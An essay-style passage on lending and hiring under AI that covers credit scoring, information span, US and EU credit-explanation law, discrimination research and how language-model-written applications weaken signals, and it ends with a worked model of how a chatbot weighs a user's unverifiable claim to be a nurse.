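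Banks that used AI scoring treated long-standing customers much the same in 2019 and 2020. In 2019 they gave these customers better terms than other banks did for a relationship of the same length, but in 2020 the difference was not significant. AI scoring therefore seems to have reduced both the disadvantage of a long relationship in normal times and the extra help it brought in a crisis. The effects on firms' investment and employment were small.

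Only 9 of 124 banks used AI scoring at the start of 2019, and 14 of 117 did at the end of 2020. The banks that used it tended to be larger. The researchers controlled for differences between banks but had to leave out every firm with only one bank, and those firms probably depend most on a banker who knows them. A long relationship may also reflect an unwritten promise of help in bad times, which a bank could keep without knowing anything special about the firm.

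### What a wider test can cover

If AI models keep taking in new kinds of data, loan officers may have less soft information to add. He, Huang and Parlatore (2024), in *Information Span in Credit Market Competition*, distinguish two ways a lender's test of borrowers can improve. It becomes more precise if it measures the same things more accurately, and its span grows if it covers things that only a person could judge before. In their example, loan officers used to visit farms to look at crop rotation and the state of the barns, and satellite images now show lenders some of this.

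In their model, a borrower succeeds only if three sets of characteristics are all sound. The first set has always been hard information, the second has become hard through technology, and the third is still soft. They measure span by the probability that something in the second set is unsound, because this is the additional risk that the wider test covers.

Suppose each of the three sets is sound with probability 0.9, and the lender's test is right 80 percent of the time. If the test covers only the first set, about 21 percent of the borrowers who pass will fail anyway. Making the test perfectly accurate reduces this share only to 19 percent, because the test still doesn't cover the other two sets. Extending the 80 percent test to the second set reduces the share to 15 percent.

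Span also affects competition between banks. A bank without local knowledge tends to win the borrowers that a better-informed rival has turned down or wants to charge more, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Wider span eases this problem because the less-informed bank can see part of what its rival knows, but more precision often increases the rival's advantage.

The slider trial fits this explanation fairly well. Small private firms are traditionally hard for outsiders to judge, but people improved on the model only for firms without social media accounts. The model may already have covered much of what suppliers knew about the firms that had them.

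The theory assumes that some characteristics stay soft but can't determine how many. In Zhejiang, the model already used language models and image recognition for some of its data, yet officers' comments were still associated with better results in 2024.

### Language models in the loan office

Language models could widen the span of information much further, since they can read an officer's notes or the transcript of a call. Liu wrote in 2020 that it was hard to train a computer to adapt in conversation as well as people do. Language models can now hold such a conversation, so a lender could have one conduct the interview and ask about the fall in cash flow.

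There is little direct evidence yet on whether this would help predict repayment. Much of the recent work gives language models hard information written as text. *LendNova* (2026) assesses credit risk from the raw text of credit bureau records. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a project at Erste Bank to check applications against the bank's lending policy.

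In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave GPT a borrower's credit profile and asked it to act as that borrower and predict whether it would repay. With this first, simple prompt, GPT scored 50.5 percent at telling good loans from bad, on a measure where guessing scores 50. This shows that the prompt was poorly suited to the task, but we can infer very little from it about what a current model could learn from a 30-minute interview.

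A single language model could also apply the same standard to every transcript, unlike a group of officers rating honesty from 1 to 5. But if a borrower's son promises to help pay the interest, the model can only compare his promise with thousands of similar ones, so it can't tell whether he will keep it.

Loan officers' notes may also become less reliable if a model uses them to help decide which loans to approve. An officer on commission would have a reason to write that an applicant has a helpful son even when it isn't true. The lender would have to keep checking whether the notes still predict repayment.

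To measure what its officers add, the Zhejiang lender could record their interviews and have a model score each transcript before the officer decides. It could then compare the model's scores and the officers' decisions with what borrowers repaid.

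## Laws that require reasons for a credit decision

A lender can check its officers by comparing their decisions with what borrowers later repay. A rejected applicant has no such records and may never learn the reason. Laws in the United States and the European Union therefore require many lenders to give reasons. The case for an explanation that outsiders can follow is stronger for credit decisions than for most others, because applicants bear the result and lenders have a long history of refusing people for bad reasons.

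### What a US lender has to tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans American lenders from discriminating by race, religion, national origin, sex and several other characteristics. It covers business loans as well as consumer loans, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the regulation's text, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough for the lender to say that she didn't meet its internal standards or that her credit score was too low.

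The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to things in the applicant's record that this person reviewed. If a scoring system made it, the reasons must be factors the system scored, even an odd one such as the age of the applicant's car. If an applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

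The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so listing "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

Even a simple scorecard doesn't always have one correct list of reasons. Under the commentary, a lender can cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who barely passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below all applicants. The two methods give different reasons in this invented example.

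| Points scored | The applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Card balances | 15 | 27 | 40 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is furthest behind on length of credit history, by 15 points. Compared with everyone, she is furthest behind on card balances, by 25 points. Identifying the main reason for a decision is harder with a neural network, where the effect of one factor can depend on all the others.

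### The lost contract

Suppose the owner of a printing shop with yearly sales of $600,000 applies for a loan of $80,000. Her credit score is fine, but her sales fell by a third last year. She says that her largest customer closed down. The loan officer suspects that the customer left because of late deliveries, which would mean that others may follow. The officer's only evidence is the way the owner answered her questions. If the officer had believed the owner's explanation, she would have approved the loan.

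Lenders generally owe a fuller notice to businesses with revenue of $1 million or less, as Cobalt Intelligence's *Auto Lenders Hand Underwriting and Collections to AI Agents* explains. The lender may rely on the revenue the owner states to decide which notice to send, and then has to choose a reason for its decision.

| Reason on the notice | Could the lender give it? |
|---|---|
| Did not meet our internal standards | No, it is too vague |
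| Too little time in business | No, the officer didn't consider this |
| Application incomplete | Only if the lender can't decide without something the owner could supply |
| Fall in sales | Not by itself, because the officer would have accepted the fall if she had believed the explanation |
| Explanation for the loss of a major customer | Yes, this is what decided the matter |

Citing the fall in sales would hide the principal reason, though it is tempting because the fall is true and on file. The last reason is accurate and specific. On a plain reading of the commentary, the officer doesn't have to prove that the owner's story was false. A cautious lender might still avoid this wording because the owner is likely to argue with it.

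The lender would usually do better to ask for evidence before it refuses. It can send a written notice listing what is missing, such as a letter about the customer's closure, bank statements showing when the payments stopped, and delivery records. If the owner doesn't reply in time, the lender has met its obligations for that notice, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. But the lender can't call the application incomplete just to avoid giving a reason. If the file contains enough for a decision, the lender must decide and give its actual reasons. It could also offer the owner a smaller loan.

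Asking for documents lets the officer check part of her doubt. If a closure letter shows that she was wrong, a good borrower gets the loan. If she is still uneasy after reading it, she has to work out why. The reason might be something real, such as a vague answer about new customers, but if it is only the owner's accent, she has no lawful reason to refuse.

### A ten-euro phone contract in Austria

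European law requires more explanation when a machine makes the decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, part of the group that grew out of Tappan's Mercantile Agency. The customer asked how the assessment worked, citing a right in EU data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

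In that ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the court held that the company must explain the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how much different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if her income had been €200 a month higher. Giving her only a formula isn't enough. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

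This right covers automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The right does not cover a loan officer's decision to refuse someone on a hunch, without using a score.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which will add duties to test data, keep logs and provide human oversight. An amendment postponed most of these duties to December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. That right is in a separate chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so its practical force before December 2027 is uncertain. The court's ruling already applies because it rests on the older data protection law.

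### American rules in late 2026

The CFPB had explained in two circulars how Regulation B applies to AI. In the first, it told lenders that they couldn't excuse themselves by calling their technology too complicated or opaque (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In the second, it told them not to pick a reason from its sample form unless the reason was accurate (CFPB, 2023). For instance, the law firm Venable (2023) explained that a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not the form's "insufficient credit references". The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the bureau had issued the second circular without public input and in conflict with existing law.

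The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation and its commentary remain, and the commentary makes no exception for complex models, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. In the trade press, Cobalt Intelligence still treats the circulars as current, and *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" so similar to the withdrawn 2022-03 that the number may be a mistake.

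Bank supervisors have loosened their guidance too. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued *Model Risk Management* (2026) jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The document replaced guidance from 2011 and rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. It excludes generative and agentic AI, and supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring it.

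In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "super intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework doesn't change banks' legal duties, though the OCC warns that complex and opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain. The framework sets no enforceable standards. Better Markets, an advocacy group, complained that it leaves borrowers unprotected, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI and independent audits of lending models.

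Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct it (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

### What an applicant can do with a reason

A reason lets the applicant correct a mistake. Without one, she doesn't know whether to look for a wrong address or somebody else's unpaid bill. In the study described in the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act*, 1,001 people checked their credit reports. About one in five got an error corrected, and about one in twenty had an error serious enough that fixing it could have gotten them a cheaper loan.

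Lenders have little reason to look for these mistakes themselves. In the example of the hundred borrowers, correcting a wrong refusal earns the lender only 5, while a default costs it 50, and the lender can't tell from its repayment records which refusals were wrong. The people it refused can object only if they know why they were refused, which is a good argument for legally requiring lenders to explain their decisions.

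Having to give reasons may also make the officer more careful before she decides, because she may notice that she has no true reason to write down. She could invent one, but the file might contradict it, particularly if she approved other people with the same problem.

### Discrimination by officers and by models

Prejudice is hard to distinguish from judgment in a single case, so researchers look for it across many cases. For *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (2016), Hanson, Hawley and colleagues emailed American loan officers under names that suggested a Black or a white sender. A name that suggested a Black sender reduced the chance of a reply by as much as lowering the sender's credit score by 71 points. Overall, about 1.8 percent of the officers discriminated by not replying.

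The gaps in formal refusals are smaller. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) found that minority applicants were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be turned down than white applicants with similar recorded risks. Risk factors missing from the researchers' data explained at least part of that difference.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, compared interest rates on mortgages for which lenders bore no credit risk, so a borrower's riskiness could not justify a higher rate. The 2019 draft found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on home-purchase mortgages, and that the gap was 40 percent smaller at online lenders that used algorithms. The version published in 2022 found that online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders'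 on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some government-insured loans.

Someone who never applies because a lender ignored their email gets no notice of refusal, and neither does someone who accepts a slightly higher rate. The duty to give reasons for a refusal also doesn't cover favouritism. The officers in Zhejiang who lost money lending to borrowers from their own province would not have had to explain those loans, because they had approved them.

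Models can also treat groups unequally even when no loan officer is prejudiced. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictably Unequal?* that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain when mortgage lenders moved from older statistical methods to machine learning. An applicant can't detect unequal treatment from her own notice. A reason such as "length of residence" may be accurate and still count against one group much more often than another.

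Lawyers call the harm from such a neutral-looking rule disparate impact. In April 2026 the CFPB removed liability for it from Regulation B, effective July 21, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the changes (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). Two organizations sued in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). If the amendments survive in court, applicants will keep their right to reasons but lose much of the protection against harmful patterns that only show up across thousands of decisions.

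Replacing officers with a model can sometimes reduce bias. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British lender that assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random. The examiners were biased against immigrants and older people when judged by long-run profit, but not when judged by the short-run measure the lender used to evaluate them. The bias therefore came at least partly from what the lender rewarded, and the researchers estimate that a model trained to predict long-run profit could have removed it while earning more.

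### Borrowers who share the officer's religion or caste

In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2017) found that loans went bad less often when the officer and borrower shared a religion or caste. If officers favoured their own group out of prejudice, they should accept worse risks from it, and those loans should go bad more often. The study used records from an Indian bank that rotated its officers, so borrowers gained or lost an officer of their own group for reasons unrelated to their finances.

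Borrowers with an officer from their own group got more credit and put up less collateral. They also repaid better, even after that officer had left, which suggests they weren't repaying only as a favour to her or because she could shame them in front of their neighbours. Loan sizes within the group also varied more, as they would if the officer could tell stronger borrowers from weaker ones. The researchers conclude that a shared background helped mostly by giving officers better information.

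The officers' knowledge was real but unfairly distributed. A farmer whose caste had no officer at the branch was worse off because nobody there could assess him well, even if nobody disliked him. In Zhejiang, a shared home province was associated with worse lending, so the same kind of tie can either give an officer useful information or lead to favours.

Requiring loan officers to prove their judgments would take credit away from borrowers they understood without giving any to borrowers they didn't understand. Hiring officers from more groups looks more promising. *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* (Frame, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that minority applicants in the United States were more likely to get a mortgage when they dealt with a minority loan officer, and that these loans defaulted less often.

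Relying on the credit record alone wouldn't make access to credit equal either. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that American credit scores predict default less accurately for historically underserved groups, largely because their files contain less information. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. An officer's in-person judgment can help people with thin files more than other applicants, but it can also harm them more if the officer is prejudiced.

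### What explanations cost

There is little evidence on whether these laws make lending decisions less accurate. In principle, they don't have to. Liu's model of Chinese borrowers used 147 variables, and Regulation B would let an American lender use that many, if they were lawful, and disclose only the principal ones. But a lender worried about lawsuits might drop a useful variable that sounds strange in a letter, or choose a simpler model.

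The closest evidence comes from *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), which draws on 13 interviews at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. Bankers saw little problem with explaining consumer loan decisions because their models were simple, and one used only about ten variables. The bank using that model deliberately hid its details from staff so that they couldn't game it. This was a sensible precaution, since officers at the other European bank had gamed their system through the data they entered.

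Explanation mattered more for models that estimate how much capital a bank must hold. Bankers expected more advanced AI to perform better for these models but hesitated to use it because approval took so long. A new kind of model had to run alongside the old one for at least three years, and the first bank to try a new method could expect to wait at least a year and a half for approval. This suggests that demanding checks keep banks on simpler models. But supervisors had to approve the whole model, which is a much heavier requirement than sending an applicant a letter.

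Such demands can grow, as they have for government agencies. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American courts came to require records and reasons because they could not judge technical decisions themselves. Agencies responded with defensive paperwork. One revision of an air pollution standard changed a single number, but it took three years and came with a 200-page preamble. Lenders' notices are much shorter, though the managers in Stein's model who over-document their projects respond to a similar incentive.

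Researchers might get a better test by comparing applicants just below Regulation B's $1 million revenue threshold with those just above it, much as others compared borrowers on either side of a credit score of 620. If lenders use fewer variables or predict default less well just below the threshold, the fuller notice required there may be the reason. The difference might be small, since larger firms can also ask for written reasons.

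### Reasons without proof

The printing shop's officer had to state her real reason, but she didn't have to prove that the owner was lying. A duty to prove her reasons would change her decisions much more. Of the hundred borrowers in the earlier example, the officer refuses seven who would default and nine who would repay. Suppose she may refuse someone only if she can prove her grounds to an outsider, and that she can never prove a case against someone who would repay.

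| What the law requires of a refusal | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true reason | 81 | 3 | +255 |
| Proof, which she has for 6 of the 7 bad borrowers | 90 | 4 | +250 |
| Proof, which she has for 3 of the 7 | 90 | 7 | +100 |

If she can document nearly all her doubts, requiring proof costs the lender almost nothing and nine more good borrowers get loans. If she can document fewer than half, the lender gives up 155, and four more people take on loans they can't repay. A legislature could reasonably accept some of that loss to help the nine good borrowers, but requiring proof would be a much bigger step than requiring an honest letter.

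American law requires proof in one case. A lender that scores applicants by age must show, from its scoring system's results over many borrowers, that the system is statistically sound. It doesn't have to prove that any particular applicant would have defaulted.

An AI lender could tell each applicant which factors counted against her and show a regulator how well its predictions had matched repayment for each group of borrowers. Reasons generated by a language model would be harder to trust, because they may not be the ones that produced its answer.

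## Written applications after language models made them cheap

The owner of the printing shop could support her story with a letter showing that her customer had closed. Borrowers on Prosper.com, a US website where members of the public bid to fund each other's loans, often made statements that nobody could check. Michels (2012), in *Do Unverifiable Disclosures Matter?*, found that each additional unverifiable statement was associated with an interest rate 1.27 percentage points lower and 8 percent more bidding. The statements were voluntary and cost nothing to make, so in theory lenders should have ignored them.

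Applicants whose stories stressed their trustworthiness got noticeably lower rates, which shows only that lenders believed them. It is doubtful that the lenders should have, because these applicants didn't default significantly less often than others.

Some other signals on Prosper were more reliable. *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep* found that borrowers with friends on the site paid lower rates and defaulted less, and that the size of the effect depended on who the friends were. Borrowers also had to name the highest interest rate they would accept. *Signaling in Online Credit Markets* (Kawai, Onishi and Uetake, 2012) found that naming a low maximum could credibly signal a low risk of default. A borrower who names a low maximum is more likely to get no loan. Someone who expects to repay may take that risk to get a lower rate, because she will actually pay the interest, while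 someone who expects to default cares more about getting the money.

### Why a letter can be worth reading

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence described this kind of message, a costly signal, which is informative because people who have some quality can send it more easily than people who don't. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The tribe has no use for the lion, but only strong hunters find it worthwhile to try. Once the tribe gets guns, weaker hunters can kill lions too, so a kill shows very little about a person's strength as a hunter.

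A job application can work the same way. Suppose a tailored letter raises a programmer's chance of getting a job by 2 percentage points, and the job would leave her $100 better off. The letter is then worth $2 to her. A good programmer understands the job and writes the letter in two minutes, while a weak one needs ten minutes to write something equally convincing. If each values her time at 50 cents a minute, the letter costs the good programmer $1 and the weak one $5, so only the good one writes it. An employer can then learn something about the applicant from the letter, even if nothing in it can be checked.

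If both applicants have a tool that writes the letter in half a minute, the letter costs each of them 25 cents and both send it. The letter is then cheap talk, so the employer learns nothing from it.

A reader can rely on a claim she can't check if faking it would leave the faker worse off and honest people can still make it without losing out.

### Coding jobs on Freelancer.com

Even before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short-term work, spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing a proposal. Even so, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that employers paid close attention to these proposals. The study covered about 61,000 jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between 2021 and mid-2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Each application consisted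 of a short proposal and a price.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions, which counted double, covered how well the proposal fitted the job, for example whether the worker had read the details and understood how complex the task was. A worker got zero on these five if her proposal was nearly identical to another she had sent. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

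The table shows what happened to the score, which runs from 0 to 18. A "typical rise" is one standard deviation.

| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a typical rise in score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star finish that goes with a typical rise in score | About 5 percentage points | About 0 |

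Employers still gave tailored proposals some weight in 2024, but 42 percent less than before. They probably should have given them even less, because a proposal's tailoring score no longer predicted who would do the job well. This result comes from only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

The time a worker spent on her application predicted a good result almost as well in 2024 as it had before. But employers can't see that time, and they could no longer infer it from the proposal. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, and among these, the ones that took longer scored lower.

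The average job also drew 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29. The extra reading may partly explain why employers paid less attention to proposals, but it doesn't explain why high scores were no longer associated with good work.

### The same market without the signal

Those measurements don't show how losing the signal changed who got hired, because language models also changed how programmers work and which jobs employers post. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. Employers in the simulation choose workers based on price and what the site shows about them, such as reputation and country.

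In this simulated market, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fall by 5 percent. Employers end up about as well off, because they pay less for worse work, while workers as a group lose 4 percent of what they gained from the market.

Without informative proposals, workers have to compete mainly on price. Better workers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so many of them can't win that way. Able workers with high costs lose the most, and employers hire them 24 percent less often. Reputation doesn't make up for this, because the traits employers can see on the site account for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

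The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still got a little use out of it, or thought they did. The model also has to infer workers' ability from the prices they asked and the time they spent applying. The 19 and 14 percent figures therefore estimate what a total loss of the signal would do on this one site, and nobody has counted such changes among actual hires.

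### One letter in six

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the site's writing tool using 5 million cover letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, based on how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the job post. Only members on the more expensive plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with everyone else before and after the launch.

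Using the tool made letters much more tailored, and the weakest writers gained the most. The tool also seems to have raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 3.6 percentage points, from about 7 percent. This estimate is only weakly significant, and the benefit faded after two months.

The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 percent across the whole market, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers fell by 79 percent. Yet workers had used the tool for only 17 percent of the letters. They may have written some of the others with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. But even a minority of users can reduce the benefit of tailoring for people who still write their own letters, if employers can't tell the letters apart. Suppose that 10 applicants in 100 used to write well-tailored letters by hand. If 17 others start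 using the tool, an employer sees 27 well-tailored letters, and only 10 of them show any effort.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. This is consistent with the simulation, in which the number of hires also barely changes. Employers can fill just as many jobs while hiring worse workers.

Most workers who used the tool sent its drafts almost unchanged, but the same worker was still more likely to get an offer when she spent longer editing.

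Lenders who read applications have a similar problem. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* estimates that if lenders kept judging applications as before, borrowers' use of language models would raise the rate of mistaken approvals by 8.3 percentage points, more than doubling it. The damage is smaller once lenders adjust.

### Cover letters to four companies

Freelance proposals are short and mostly about the task. A cover letter for a first permanent job contains more about the applicant, which may be harder to fake with a language model. *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics in 2026) tested this with two field experiments.

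In one experiment, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers let some students use ChatGPT and blocked it for the others. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the two groups. ChatGPT raised the grades by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained more.

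Help from ChatGPT didn't make recruiters more likely to want to interview an applicant. They cared most about her motivation and how clearly she wrote. ChatGPT improved generic parts of the letters, such as the introduction, but not the part about why she wanted the job, although students repeatedly asked for help with that. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39 percent but also used longer words, so the letters seemed no clearer overall.

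In the second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at telling which writers had used ChatGPT. When the researchers told them which writers had used it, the recruiters became more favourable towards the best letters written without it, so they valued the effort when they knew about it.

The students used GPT-3.5, the best free version in spring 2024. If a student answered a few of a current model's questions about her life, it might generate a convincing paragraph about her motivation, so that part of the letter may no longer be hard to fake. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used a model of the job market to estimate how much efficiency the market loses when the signal is weaker, and found a loss of at most 0.8 percent.

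### When the tool makes experts easier to spot

Written applications can still help distinguish between applicants when language models make them easier to write. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that this depends on who gains most from using the models.

Suppose half of all applicants are experts. Without the tool, an expert's letter is worth 6 points on average and a non-expert's is worth 4. Luck adds a point, subtracts a point or does nothing, with equal chances. The employer can tell that a letter worth 6 or 7 came from an expert and that one worth 3 or 4 came from a non-expert. A 5 could come from either, so she has to guess. Across all applicants, she is wrong about 17 percent of the time. The table shows how different tools would change this, assuming the employer knows how the tool works.

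| Points the tool adds | Expert's average | Non-expert's average | Employer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 17% |
| 2 for everyone | 8 | 6 | 17% |
| 1 or 3 at random | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 for experts, 2 for non-experts | 7 | 6 | 33% |
| 1 for experts, 3 for non-experts | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| 2 for experts, 1 for non-experts | 8 | 5 | 0% |

If a language model improves all applicants' letters equally, the employer is no worse off. If it helps non-experts more, experts and non-experts become harder to tell apart. If it helps experts more, they become easier to identify, and the employer should want everyone to use it.

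In the third row, experts and non-experts gain the same on average, but the employer still makes more mistakes because the tool adds another source of luck. Experts therefore have to gain enough more than non-experts to outweigh that noise. By the paper's formula, if expertise, luck and the gain from the tool all vary equally, the correlation between expertise and the gain must be above about 0.37. In theory, employers could also learn more if the tool helped non-experts so much that they wrote better letters than experts, because a plain letter would then be a sign of expertise. Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely, and non-experts would presumably soon learn to write plainly.

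They tested the idea in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or startup pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. Each person first wrote without ChatGPT and could then use it to revise. Evaluators with experience in the field estimated the chance that each writer was an expert. Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, the evaluators knew whether ChatGPT had been available.

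Writers' access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 percent on measures of uncertainty and proportional error. The simplest measure, average squared error, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance. The evaluators allowed for the tool, giving writers an average 45 percent chance of being experts with or without it, but they found it harder to tell which writers were experts when ChatGPT was available.

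The result was reversed for writers from countries where English isn't the main language. Experts gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, and evaluators made fewer errors. The researchers suggest that someone with weak English who has spent years in the field of education still knows its English terms, and can steer ChatGPT better than a newcomer. A second measure of accuracy showed no significant difference between the two groups of countries, so the finding needs replicating, preferably with a newer model that depends less on the user's English.

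An employer's choice of task can influence which applicants gain most from language models. Many applicants can use one to write a nearly perfect one-page letter, which leaves experts no room to do better. In the podcast, Fradkin suggests that an open-ended task, such as analysing a dataset, leaves more room, so an applicant who knows the subject might use the same tool to increase their lead over the others.

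### Reviews, tests and trial jobs

Evaluators in the ChatGPT experiment said they would pay 6 to 9 percent more for better evidence, such as a background check, when writers could use ChatGPT. They didn't have to spend their own money, so this shows the direction of the change better than its size. In a follow-up survey, people judging job applicants most often preferred interviews.

After the writing tool arrived on Freelancer.com, employers turned partly to reputation. The correlation between a worker's review score and her chance of a callback rose by 5 percent, while the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 percent. Reviews therefore replaced only a little of the information employers had lost.

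Live interviews and supervised tests are harder to fake, as long as applicants can't use a language model during them, but they are expensive for small jobs. The average winning bid in Galdin and Silbert's data was about $110, and spending half an hour with each of several candidates could cost an employer a good part of that. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports another suggestion from Galdin, to hire someone for the first tenth of a job as a trial. A lender can similarly start a new borrower with a small loan.

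Some employers will have a language model read the applications instead. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* cites simulations in which applicants were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted if they used the same model as the employer than if they sent a human-written résumé. An employer who screens this way may just be selecting people who chose the same software.

Newcomers have the most to lose from a shift to reputation. A good programmer with no reviews could once spend two minutes on a letter showing that she understood the job. Now her letter looks like everyone else's, and she can't get reviews until somebody hires her. In Galdin and Silbert's data from Freelancer.com, workers who had never won a job on the site sent 13 percent of applications before ChatGPT and 21 percent afterwards.

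A new worker can still cut her price to get a first job, if she can afford to. An employer has little reason to take a chance on her at the normal price, because later employers get much of the benefit of finding out that she is good. The platform also earns money from those later jobs, so it has more reason than any single employer to pay for a trial.

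## AI assistants and claims they cannot check

A chatbot rarely gets feedback on whether its decision was right, whereas a platform that pays for a trial job finds out within days whether the newcomer's code works. Suppose a user writes that she is a nurse and asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Whether the chatbot answers or refuses, usually nobody finds out who she was or what she did next. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, encounter similar claims. They might read in a company's instructions that a task is authorized, or in an email in the files that the finance director has approved a payment.

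In each case, the AI system, like the bank's head office, must decide how much to rely on claims from someone who may gain by misleading it.

### What a nurse's claim is worth

Suppose 100 people ask the chatbot about the painkiller and 20 of them are nurses. Half of the nurses mention that they are nurses, which makes 10 true claims. Of the other 80, 5 percent falsely claim to be nurses, which makes 4 false claims. So 10 of the 14 claims, or about 71 percent, are true.

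Whether 71 percent is high enough depends on the stakes. Say a full answer is worth 1 to a nurse and does harm of 2, on average, if anyone else gets it. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, answering gains *p* × benefit and loses (1 − *p*) × harm. The chatbot should therefore answer if

*p* > harm / (harm + benefit)

which is two-thirds here. At 71 percent it should answer.

Now suppose people learn that claiming to be a nurse gets them the answer, and half of the 80 askers who aren't nurses start doing it. There are then 40 false claims and still only 10 true ones, so 20 percent of the claims are true. Nurses also make up 20 percent of all 100 askers, so the claim is no evidence that someone is a nurse, and the chatbot should refuse.

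| Non-nurses who claim to be nurses | False claims | Share of claims that are true | Result of answering everyone who claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 71% | +2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 67% | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 20% | −70 |

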